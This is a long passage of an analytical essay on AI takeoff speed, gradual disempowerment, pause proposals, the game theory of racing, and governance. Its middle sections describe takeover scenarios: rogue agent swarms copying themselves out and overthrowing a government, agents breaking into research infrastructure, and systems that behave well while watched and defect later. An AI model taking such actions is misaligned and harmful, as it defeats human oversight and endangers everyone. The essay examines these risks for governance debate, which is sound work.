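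Naam expects AI to keep improving incredibly fast by the standards of other technologies, but he says he could be wrong and asks for better data. METR published some in November, in its assessment of Anthropic. Even Cotra's reading of that assessment doesn't refute Naam, because AI could double the pace of research once without setting off an explosion. Naam's view would be in serious doubt if each acceleration caused another of similar size. Cotra calculates that, in that case, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

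Naam also thinks that benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of how long a task, in human working time, AI systems can complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the figure OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

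Those gaps are large, but exponential growth can close them fairly soon. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the length of real tasks AI can do doubled every four months, for example, AI would take about 20 months to reach the level that benchmarks assign it today. Naam's stronger evidence against the forecasts is that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than forecast from June to October, so the gap was widening, though four months is a short period on which to base a trend.

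### Power without customers

Slow adoption protects people only if an AI needs them to adopt it. Regulators can keep an AI doctor out of hospitals for years because the company that sells it obeys the law. A misaligned system that had escaped its developer's control wouldn't wait for regulators' approval before acting.

*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises Christiano's takeover scenario. A swarm of an AI company's own agents goes rogue, gains effective control of the company and copies itself to computers outside. Billions of superhumanly capable copies then take control of infrastructure that runs on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government. Häggström compares the scenario to a much larger version of the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

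Narayanan's speed limit applies much more to some of these steps than to others. The agents can take over the company's computers and copy themselves without building a factory or winning customers. Overthrowing a government looks harder, because armies and power stations depend on people who can refuse to cooperate, and because the agents might have had little practice at anything like it. Slow adoption would also help the defenders, since a rogue system has less to seize in a country that has connected fewer essential services to AI.

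Patel writes that Christiano thinks training in a data centre could be enough to produce a system that humans would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Christiano and people who stress real-world practice disagree about how well skills learned in simulations would transfer to the world. A company might be able to find out how well they transfer by testing its systems on unfamiliar physical and social tasks, but it would have to do so before the systems became dangerous.

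People use "timelines" to mean different things, which causes some of the confusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes the time until AI reaches some capability, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until the point of no return. Slow adoption delays the physical effects, but it delays the point of no return only if an AI has to transform the economy before people lose the ability to stop it.

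The argument from slow adoption is hard to combine with Christiano's. He expected weaker systems to change the world so much that nobody could miss what was happening, which requires companies and governments to adopt them quickly. If adoption takes decades, most people will see little change while the systems inside AI companies become far more capable. The delays would protect people from AI's economic effects but also remove one of their clearest warnings.

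Even people with long timelines don't treat the delays as a guarantee. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation, but he still sees around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts that chance above 50%. They agree that the difference isn't huge and that the world needs a plan in either case.

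### Christiano in November 2026

Christiano now thinks there may be very little time. In November 2026 he gave three public lectures in Toronto and then recorded the interview with Patel. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but stressed that he spoke as a private citizen.

Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano began by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would "call the shots" and that a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military. He thought the chance of this was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He also saw a meaningful risk within six to twelve months.

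In the interview, Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" that superintelligence would arrive within a year if developers didn't slow down. He put the risk of a takeover over that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers pressed ahead without serious precautions. He says these personal judgements rest partly on recent events, including the mathematical results and METR's findings about Anthropic.

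The new forecast is hard to fit with the slow takeoff he described in 2018. For the four-year doubling to come before superintelligence in late 2027, the economy would have had to double since late 2023, and it has grown far more slowly than that. The takeoff could still count as slow by his definition if superintelligence took several years to have much effect on output. Otherwise it would be fast, an outcome he once gave about a one-in-three chance.

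Christiano's belief in continuous progress has held up much better. Coding assistants improved step by step, as he had predicted, and his forecast doesn't depend on anyone suddenly discovering a missing insight. He worries that automating AI development will rapidly increase the amount and quality of research labour, which is the process he described in 2021. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks this is remarkably close to what Christiano might have said in 2016, apart from the timing. But there is now less reason to think that continuous progress will bring an already transformed world and years of obvious warning. Christiano now doubts that companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong.

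He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect their work from theft. Otherwise, a company that slowed down because it found its AI too dangerous could have its models or methods stolen by an adversary that kept going. Constantin reports him saying "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work. If amateurs can do that, a company can hardly count on keeping out a foreign intelligence service.

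Christiano thinks fixing security would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. He already sees a meaningful risk of takeover within about that time, so companies that waited for a clearer warning might not finish soon enough. Security also wouldn't be enough by itself, because he doesn't think any single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He admits that few people share his view of a pause, but he thinks one would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

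A pause could make a later takeoff more abrupt. Christiano himself thought in 2021 that an abrupt takeoff would be very likely if people held back from using AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds. Developers who stopped work on algorithms but kept buying chips might see progress jump when they resumed. The extra months would still be worth having if the companies used them to secure their systems and learn how to control them, but a pause that achieved neither could leave people with less time to react afterwards.

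## The case that humans can lose their part without any sudden jump

Some researchers think humans could lose control of their future over decades, without a fast takeoff. Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave the idea its usual name in their January 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They describe a slow loss of control that could happen without any AI system rebelling or even wanting power, and that would leave humans "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (quoted in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, 2026).

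The idea still assumes that AI keeps getting better, though the improvement can be steady. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds that they all assume continued improvement.

### How people stop being needed

According to Kulveit and colleagues, the economy, culture and the state have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't run without them.

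Employers have to pay people enough that they turn up for work, and workers then influence what the economy produces by spending their wages. If AI does the same work for less, a company that keeps its human staff has to charge more than its rivals and loses customers. As jobs disappear, people lose their income and the power to strike.

Culture has also depended on people, because a society whose beliefs made its members stop working or die young would do badly, so such beliefs rarely spread far. Once AI does the work, a society could adopt beliefs that are terrible for humans and still grow richer. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from August 2025 that disputes much of the paper, accepts this point. AI systems would also produce most of what people read and watch.

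Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. A ruler whose soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd has to care what the crowd thinks. A government that relied on AI instead of people and was funded by taxes on AI companies would have little incentive to keep representing its citizens.

Each of these changes makes the others worse. People without wages have less money to spend on campaigns, so companies that want to automate can more easily get the laws they want. The government then depends more on those companies and less on voters. It can also use AI to influence what citizens believe, which makes it harder for them to organise. If they can't organise, they are unlikely to stop the next round of automation.

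Kulveit and colleagues say that making each AI system do what its designers intend isn't enough to prevent a gradual loss of human influence, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. They think it could end in human extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources.

In *AI 2027*, a committee of ten made the decisive choice. In the gradual case, huge numbers of managers, voters and ministers go on making real decisions, but each has little effect on the overall outcome. A hospital director who buys an AI system to diagnose patients changes how her hospital works. If she refuses, patients may go to a cheaper hospital that uses one, so her refusal barely affects how far society comes to depend on AI.

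*Reframing AI Loss of Control* sets out three ways the philosopher Adam Bales thinks AI could disempower people. It could dominate them by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in determining humanity's future. A violent takeover would involve domination, but gradual disempowerment could happen through the other two alone.

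### Losing sight of what people wanted

Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019), a year after his essay on takeoff speeds. He thought failure would probably not look like the stereotypical catastrophe, in which a malicious AI takes its makers by surprise.

Christiano's story starts with trial and error, which works best on goals that people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was good. Machine learning makes people far better at pursuing measurable goals, so society increasingly gets what it can measure. For example, a police force that aims to reduce complaints could hide its failures and suppress complaints.

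People would notice some of this and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complex for them to repair by reasoning about it, so even the repairs would rely on trial and error towards some measurable goal. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". People really would get richer for a while, and well-informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. There might never be a moment when everyone saw that things had gone wrong. In that case the first clear warning would never come, and the window would be zero however long the decline took.

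He also describes a more violent ending. Training rewards systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well while people are watching. Such systems would make themselves useful, and society would come to rely on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed at once. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures, after which the systems would have no reason to keep cooperating. People might get little warning, because if they were good at fixing small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one.

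The loss of control could also be bloodless. After years of growing dependence on automated forces, military leaders might issue an order one day and find that the forces don't carry it out.

Christiano says both problems are worse when progress is fast, but he is scared "even if we have several years". In a fast enough takeoff, he expects basically the same problems to arise inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. For him, speed aggravates the danger, whereas in Bostrom's fast takeoff it is the main reason people can't respond.

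### Too late before anything visible happens

Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020) that people who want to reduce the risk should care about the date when they can no longer do so. That date could come years before an AI holds political power, and even before anyone deploys a superhuman system.

- A developer has a superhuman AI safely contained, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. Conquering the world might still take the AI years.
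- Weak, narrow AI systems are spreading through the economy and starting a slow takeoff. Safety research is falling behind, and so much money depends on AI that political opposition makes it impossible to slow down.
- AI is good at persuasion and not much else. Public debate has become so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects will take the risk seriously.

Only the contained superhuman AI involves an extremely capable system. In the slow takeoff example, people would wish they had built a political movement earlier, when it would have faced less opposition.

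An invented example shows how the two dates can drift apart. Suppose AI systems will become impossible to remove from a country's government in 20 years. Removing them would take five years if the work began today, and every year of growing dependence adds another year to the job. Reformers who start after *t* years will then need 5 + *t* years, so they succeed only if

*t* + (5 + *t*) ≤ 20

which means starting within seven and a half years. If the job always took five years, they could wait for 15. The growing dependence has brought the point of no return forward by seven and a half years, although the systems become impossible to remove on the same date as before.

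A reader of Kokotajlo's essay objected that influence shrinks continuously, so any single date for its loss is only an approximation. Kokotajlo had already allowed for this, and noted that the loss might have begun years ago. The objection matters more for gradual disempowerment than for a fast takeover, because if influence shrinks a little each year, no particular year looks like the one in which people have to act.

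### Whether people could vote, regulate or refuse

One reply is that people would still be able to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes tying AI agents to companies with human owners, says the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment will be political, because humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI.

Delegation by itself is also harmless. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have at a given moment from the probability that they lose it permanently. A parliament that lets a central bank set interest rates gives up some influence, but it can change the bank's mandate later. To show that handing work to AI is dangerous, Kulveit and colleagues have to explain why people couldn't take that work back.

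*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes that institutions come to see human judgement as a costly bottleneck and so bypass it. Each time they do, their staff get less practice at making judgements, which makes the next bypass look more sensible. Eventually nobody has the expertise or the standing to challenge the AI's decisions, although citizens can still vote. This is a believable account of how voting could become a formality. But it is a hypothesis about government around 2049, and a country that saw the danger could require its officials to keep practising.

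*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a more detailed case against the paper, starting with money. If nobody earns wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earned wages, their pay might fall to the cost of running them, because companies can quickly build more computers. Governments could tax anything above that cost.

Kulveit replied in the comments that property and taxation both depend on a state willing to enforce them, so people would rely on the state for even more than they do now. An institution can also collect money in someone's name without giving that person control over it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has hardly any say in what it collects or how the money is spent.

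The notes' author answered that people already rely on the state completely. That seems only partly right, because workers can strike, while someone living on dividends from an automated company has no work to withhold. Many people also own very little, and another commenter noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic at the time.

On culture, the notes argue that people with money would decide what sells. Those who let AI content exploit them would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who flourished. Kulveit thinks this gets the order wrong, because culture shapes what consumers want. As an example, he says that anonymous accounts run by people with little money in India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks. The notes' author replied that humans would own the AI systems that produced the culture. That ownership would help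 only if the owners cared about more than what sells.

### Everyone, or everyone except a few

The hardest objection to answer, raised in the notes, is that it is hard to see how an American president, a Chinese leader and a few dozen executives would all lose power if their AI systems did what they wanted. They could ask a truthful AI where things were heading, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. Ordinary citizens might lose their influence, but power would then be concentrated among a small group of humans. Under a strict standard of taking part, most people would still have lost their say.

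Kulveit doubts that anyone controls a large state or company in this way. He thinks the person nominally in charge is often more like the institution's servant. He expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution too, leaving its leaders to approve whatever the systems propose. If the systems obeyed the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to resist that.

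He compares such leaders to the British monarch, since the government still does a great deal in the monarch's name. Another commenter thought the history was evidence against a gradual loss of power. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up power partly because they had seen what happened to those who didn't. If AI systems took power that way, it would look much more like an ordinary takeover than a gradual one.

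The notes' author guesses that a scenario in which all humans lose power despite successful alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats this scenario as the default unless something more dramatic goes wrong first. Neither judgement is based on measurement. They disagree largely about whether competition would push leaders to hand over power even when they could see the consequences.

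*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to build the most convincing version of the story it criticises. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several blocs of countries. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies gradually stop offering systems that tell unwelcome truths. Countries would like to make a deal, but they can't check that each other's AI will keep its promises without inspecting its code and training data, which none of them will allow. Its author found this version more convincing than expected, but still thought such a large cultural change unlikely.

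### Whether more time would help

Slowing down would solve the problem only if speed were the whole problem, but more time should at least help with research. Gradual disempowerment would take years, and in the scenario described in the notes, millions of AI systems would spend those years on alignment, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people. Systems trustworthy enough to do this work honestly could make their successors more trustworthy still. Otherwise, the main danger would be misaligned AI, which could do harm without a gradual decline.

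Better alignment would help less if Kulveit is right, because he thinks the danger remains even when AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. Companies that automate because their rivals do will face the same pressure next year. In the invented example of the government, doubling the deadline from 20 years to 40 would give reformers another ten years to start, but this would help only if they used the extra time.

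The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a slowdown that moves superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the report, gives "buy time" as the first principle of such a plan in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published. It is harder to say how much the extra time would help. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. That is one researcher's judgement, and it doesn't show how much ten more years would lower the risk.

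### Whether slower could be worse

A slower takeoff gives rivals time to catch up. That could make gradual disempowerment more likely, because competition drives it and an agreement among 20 companies is harder to reach than one among three. Christiano expected any state that slowed down alone to fall behind rapidly, both economically and militarily. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists common arguments against trying to slow AI down, including the difficulty of coordinating with the whole world and the view that people would "probably just die a few years later" anyway.

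Better AI advisers might not solve the coordination problem either. A comment under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes a hypothetical arms race among several small states, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a way out, or they might race to make binding threats. States with weaker diplomats might refuse any complicated deal for fear of losing power through it later.

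These are reasons to want everyone to slow down together, which needn't change who is ahead. Having more rivals also makes it harder for any one of them to seize control. Someone who worries mainly about a dictator with a superintelligence could reasonably prefer a race with many rivals to one with a leader far ahead, even though more rivals make a gradual loss of control more likely.

Some people concerned about AI risk used to favour moving quickly so that progress would at least be gradual, because a pause could build up a "hardware overhang", a stock of unused chips that could make progress jump afterwards. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this "a pretty bad argument" and says that racing ahead would be suicidal with alignment so far from solved.

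*Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates the claim that a pause does more harm than good from the weaker claim that it helps less than it seems to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI would reach a dangerous level in two years without a pause. If developers pause for two years, and the chips that accumulate meanwhile let them finish the remaining work in one year instead of two, they reach that level after three years. The two-year pause has then delayed it by only one year, which still helps unless the year lost at the end was worth more than the two gained at the start.

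The later years of AI development might matter most if researchers can learn how to control powerful AI only by studying systems that are nearly as powerful. If today's research already helps, the total time matters more. For gradual disempowerment, the earlier years look more valuable, because governments could use them to decide what they will never hand over to AI, before they depend on the systems they would be restricting.

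Measures to slow AI down could also do damage. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* warns that whoever strictly controlled the world's computing power would have great power and might use it to create a permanent authoritarian society. The danger is greater if democracies are already weakening when the controls come in. Most people could then lose their say to the authority they had set up to protect it, even if AI never got out of control.

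## The case that humans take part by setting the pace beforehand

A fast takeoff would result from human decisions, just as strict controls on computing power would. People would have to pay for the chips, use AI systems to develop their successors, and keep approving new versions. Some writers therefore think the most important decisions come before the takeoff. If so, people could have a large part in the outcome even if nobody could keep up once it began.

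In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he thinks the risk from AI depends heavily on what AI companies, and the societies that govern them, choose to do. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

This position answers the argument from speed only if the people who make the early decisions could realistically choose differently and know roughly what they are choosing. There are reasons to doubt both conditions.

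### What the companies intend

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company was handing a growing share of AI development to its own AI systems. It described three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, which Anthropic thinks is probably where things are heading, AI does most of the development work while people set the direction and judge the results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and people mostly check the output of a "virtual lab" run by AI.

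Anthropic says it is least certain about how alignment would go if AI systems built their successors. The systems might find solutions that people had missed. If they found none, they might be wise enough to halt development, but people would be relying on them to do so. Small faults might also compound from one system to the next until people lost control.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By March 2028, it aims to have an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI says people still decide whether to scale up, pause or release its systems. It adds that rapid recursive self-improvement isn't necessarily something to pursue, and that the decision to pursue it should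 depend on human control and "informed democratic choices".

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), says the company is working towards recursive self-improvement regardless, because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier of AI research. But he says he isn't implying that the research community as a whole should greatly accelerate, especially in the short term. The company is doing what it thinks it must to keep up, so its decision isn't quite a free choice.

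The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) puts this more bluntly in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*. She says that even after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the companies plan for less human oversight of their next systems, because there isn't enough human attention to monitor the number of AI researchers they hope to run. She imagines a research chief who is still reading one AI-written report on the next model when another arrives. Piper calls this the plan for "next spring", about a year earlier than OpenAI's published target, but her argument doesn't depend on the exact date.

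The companies could reply that people will spend more of their time on oversight, as Anthropic expects. But each piece of research could still get less of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's researchers spend a tenth of their time checking AI work today and all of it in two years, while the amount of AI research rises a thousandfold. Total oversight rises only tenfold, so each piece of research gets a hundredth of the attention it gets now.

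Keeping the formal power to pause may not help much either. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) compares the people in charge to a judge who has to decide on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". He thinks that if experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, people would find it hard to overrule a superhuman AI that argued its successor was safe.

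Conitzer also questions the hope, which OpenAI shares, that automated researchers will help solve alignment. If AI did all the alignment research, building that AI would be the last alignment work people ever did. The system would then either have the right aims or not. People would have taken part only beforehand, and Conitzer calls relying on this a "Hail Mary".

Piper thinks most people have no idea that this is the plan and would try to stop it if they knew. The plan isn't secret, since she quotes posts that the companies published. But voters can hardly have chosen a plan they haven't heard of, even if the documents are online.

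### Who would set the pace, and when

OpenAI has already shown that a company can decide on its own to pause training in response to an incident. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

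Restricting one model may do little to slow the company developing it, as a second case shows. On August 7, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its Astra model after preliminary evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power going to this class of model fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

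Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12 that companies across the AI industry must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. According to Newsday's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026), he thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers used it to improve alignment. Anthropic was already carrying out one part of his plan alone, but the rest would need other companies and governments to agree, including authoritarian ones.

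He proposed acting on his own judgement of how fast AI had advanced since the summer, rather than waiting for a disaster or a test result. He warned that within six to twelve months an AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the internet. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to adopt one of the proposals, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

In November, Amodei followed this with principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. A legal speed limit would move the decision about pace from executives to legislators, who would have to make it before any company could break the limit.

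The AI Futures Project wants to move sooner and go further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that ideally companies would pause across the industry, and governments would then make an international agreement like the one in the group's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. They consider this urgent because they forecast that a company will probably have an AI in 2027 that is so good at research that the company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They think companies aren't on track to align such a system and that China could probably steal the recipe for training it.

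Acting on a forecast gives people more time than waiting for an accident, but forecasts can be badly wrong. Less than three months before the group inferred this AI-driven speed-up, even its most aggressive model had put the chance of one that large below 4%. A government that had used that model to time a pause would have expected to have more time than the group now thinks there is.

Chan and colleagues would have policymakers prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence came in. Governments could require companies to have adequate safeguards, or to consult more widely, before continuing. They could limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period, or make companies run some automated research on networks with no outside connection. They could also work with data-centre operators on ways to pause particular research jobs. A pause would address the problem that OpenAI's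 restrictions on Astra exposed only if it also covered the jobs that replaced the paused ones.

These powers are open to abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. They also leave the exact thresholds to policymakers. Pachocki wants the law to require companies to clear "safety bars" before scaling up further. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce the bars, but somebody would still have to decide how high to set them.

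That may be the hardest part. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. One person left because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing security holes in software to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

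Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because the members were imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI, which would mostly stay on computers. Others imagined AI running factories and robots, or acting on ideas that humans couldn't understand. Good computer security might be enough in the first case and close to useless in the last. People can't choose a sensible trigger for a pause until they agree to some extent on what they are trying to prevent.

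### Whether to start when a rival might

Even a company that knew exactly when to stop might not dare to. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. In the text that Anthropic's Jack Clark reprinted, the signatories say every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, but some people at the FAR.AI event thought that was the wrong name for it.

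Conitzer tests it with a simple game. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1, and the rival's start brings it no benefit. Each start also does expected damage *r* to both players, so *r* measures the danger relative to the benefit. If the risks add up, the payoffs are:

- both start: 1 − 2*r* each
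- one starts: 1 − *r* for the player who starts, −*r* for the other
- neither starts: 0 each

The table shows what one player gets for the values of *r* that Conitzer tries. In the last column the risks don't accumulate, so two starts are no more dangerous than one.

| You | Your rival | *r* = 1/4 | *r* = 3/4 | *r* = 3/2 | *r* = 3/2, risks don't add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Starts | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |
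| Start | Holds back | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Hold back | Starts | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| Hold back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the risks add up, starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the rival does, so a selfish player starts whenever *r* is below 1. But if both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is negative when *r* is above 1/2. Between 1/2 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by starting and yet both would prefer that neither had. Below 1/2, both start and both are better off. Above 1, starting hurts even the player who does it, so selfish players hold back without a treaty.

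Conitzer says most people at the event would put *r* well above 3/2. If they were right, and the risks added together, no well-informed company would have a selfish reason to race. The companies that do race presumably think the danger is smaller, or that a rival will create it anyway.

The last column covers that second possibility, in which recursive self-improvement would either always end humanity or never do so, and nobody knows which. A second attempt then adds no danger, so once your rival has started, you gain 1 by joining in, however large *r* is. If your rival holds back, you do better to hold back too. Both players starting and both holding back are therefore stable outcomes, because neither player can gain by changing course alone.

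Game theorists call this a stag hunt, but Conitzer prefers the example of two tenants who like candles and share a building that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a single candle will burn it down. Neither tenant would light one if they lived there alone, but if the other is going to light candles anyway, each might as well enjoy their own. He suggests they could have got into this situation by habit, lighting tiny candles for years until one day the shop had only huge ones.

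The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company would gain by cheating even if it knew its rival would keep the agreement. With *r* at 3/4, cheating brings 1/4 instead of 0, so an agreement needs a penalty greater than 1/4. In the flammable house, a company would want to hold back if it could be sure its rival was doing the same, so reliable inspection might be enough. Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies between the two. With *r* at 3/2, for instance, a company would still want to follow a rival that had started, unless its own start added more than two-thirds as much damage as the rival's.

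Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. But it says companies can hide training runs far more easily than governments can hide missile silos, and that earlier arms-control inspections took decades to set up. It also says a credible pause has to specify what would trigger it, what would lift it and who would judge. It leaves all three open, and until somebody settles them, Anthropic can keep its word without ever slowing down.

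The game also assumes that both players agree on the danger. A company that put *r* at 1/4 would start regardless of what others did, and inspections wouldn't change its decision. Such a company is plausible, since a startup called Recursive already advertises its work as "safe, self-improving superintelligence". Real companies also automate one more task each month rather than pressing a single button, so there may be no obvious moment to refuse. Conitzer notes that people could create such a moment by agreeing on a clear red line.

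### Competition law and the courts

Coordination may also be illegal. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four paying AI subscribers sued the companies in federal court in California on September 18, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that most of the coordination took place on the day Amodei published his essay, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs say a joint slowdown makes subscriptions worth less and breaks antitrust law, which forbids rivals to agree not to compete.

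The plaintiffs don't object if a company slows down by itself. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't mind if companies ask the government for regulation. Their lawyer says that AI could "kill us all" if self-serving private agreements control its safety. But the lawsuit targets the remedy that Conitzer's game suggests for companies that want to stop together. Anthropic points out that a company that stops alone achieves much less, because it mainly changes who is in the lead. Legislation would avoid the problem but takes longer. Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them.

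If companies can't agree among themselves, a government could block a dangerous model. In June, as Good Morning America reported, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to do this if a model presented "unacceptable risks" in light of an outside assessment. A law could also set a test that is much harder for the government to meet, such as letting it block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

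Such a test would protect companies from a government that wanted to weaken its critics or help a favourite, which is a reasonable worry. But it would require the government to show that a catastrophe was "imminent". If models get a little more capable every month, the government may not be able to prove that any particular one is about to cause a catastrophe until too little time is left for a hearing and an appeal. A rule that took effect at an agreed level of capability would let the argument happen earlier, while a court still had time to hear it.

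### A few executives are not humanity

If the four companies agreed on a pace and the courts allowed it, a handful of executives would have decided something that affects everyone. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A slowdown that froze everyone's position would have benefited Anthropic, whatever Amodei's motives.

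Amodei himself has said he is "deeply uncomfortable" with a few AI leaders being in charge of the technology's future (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). This is to his credit, but it doesn't give anyone else a say in that future.

The best reply is that slowing down takes less away from other people than pressing on does. If executives slow down and the public disagrees, legislators can tell them to speed up again a year later. People would die waiting for cures during the delay, just as Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterwards. But if executives press on and lose control of what they build, no later vote can undo it. An unelected group needs much less of a mandate to slow down than to go ahead, because slowing down mostly leaves the decision open.

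This reply works only if somebody uses the extra time to let other people decide. During the slowdown, governments would have to pass laws or reach agreements that bind the companies that had asked for it. The reply also doesn't justify a company carrying on until someone stops it. OpenAI says that democratic choices should determine whether and how to proceed, but its target for the automated researcher is March 2028. If legislators haven't acted by then, they will have left the choice to the company.

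## How fast AI could improve itself

If OpenAI had an automated AI researcher by March 2028, the time left for anyone else to decide would depend on how quickly that researcher could build a better one. No company has yet handed over all of its research to AI, so forecasters have borrowed a model that economists use to explain how research drives economic growth. The model helps show what would make self-improvement accelerate or fade, but using it to estimate a timeline in months requires some bold guesses.

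### The growth model

The standard model goes back to the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 described two effects that slow research down. As Ord explains them, researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, and the easiest ideas go first. Applied to AI software, the model is

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>

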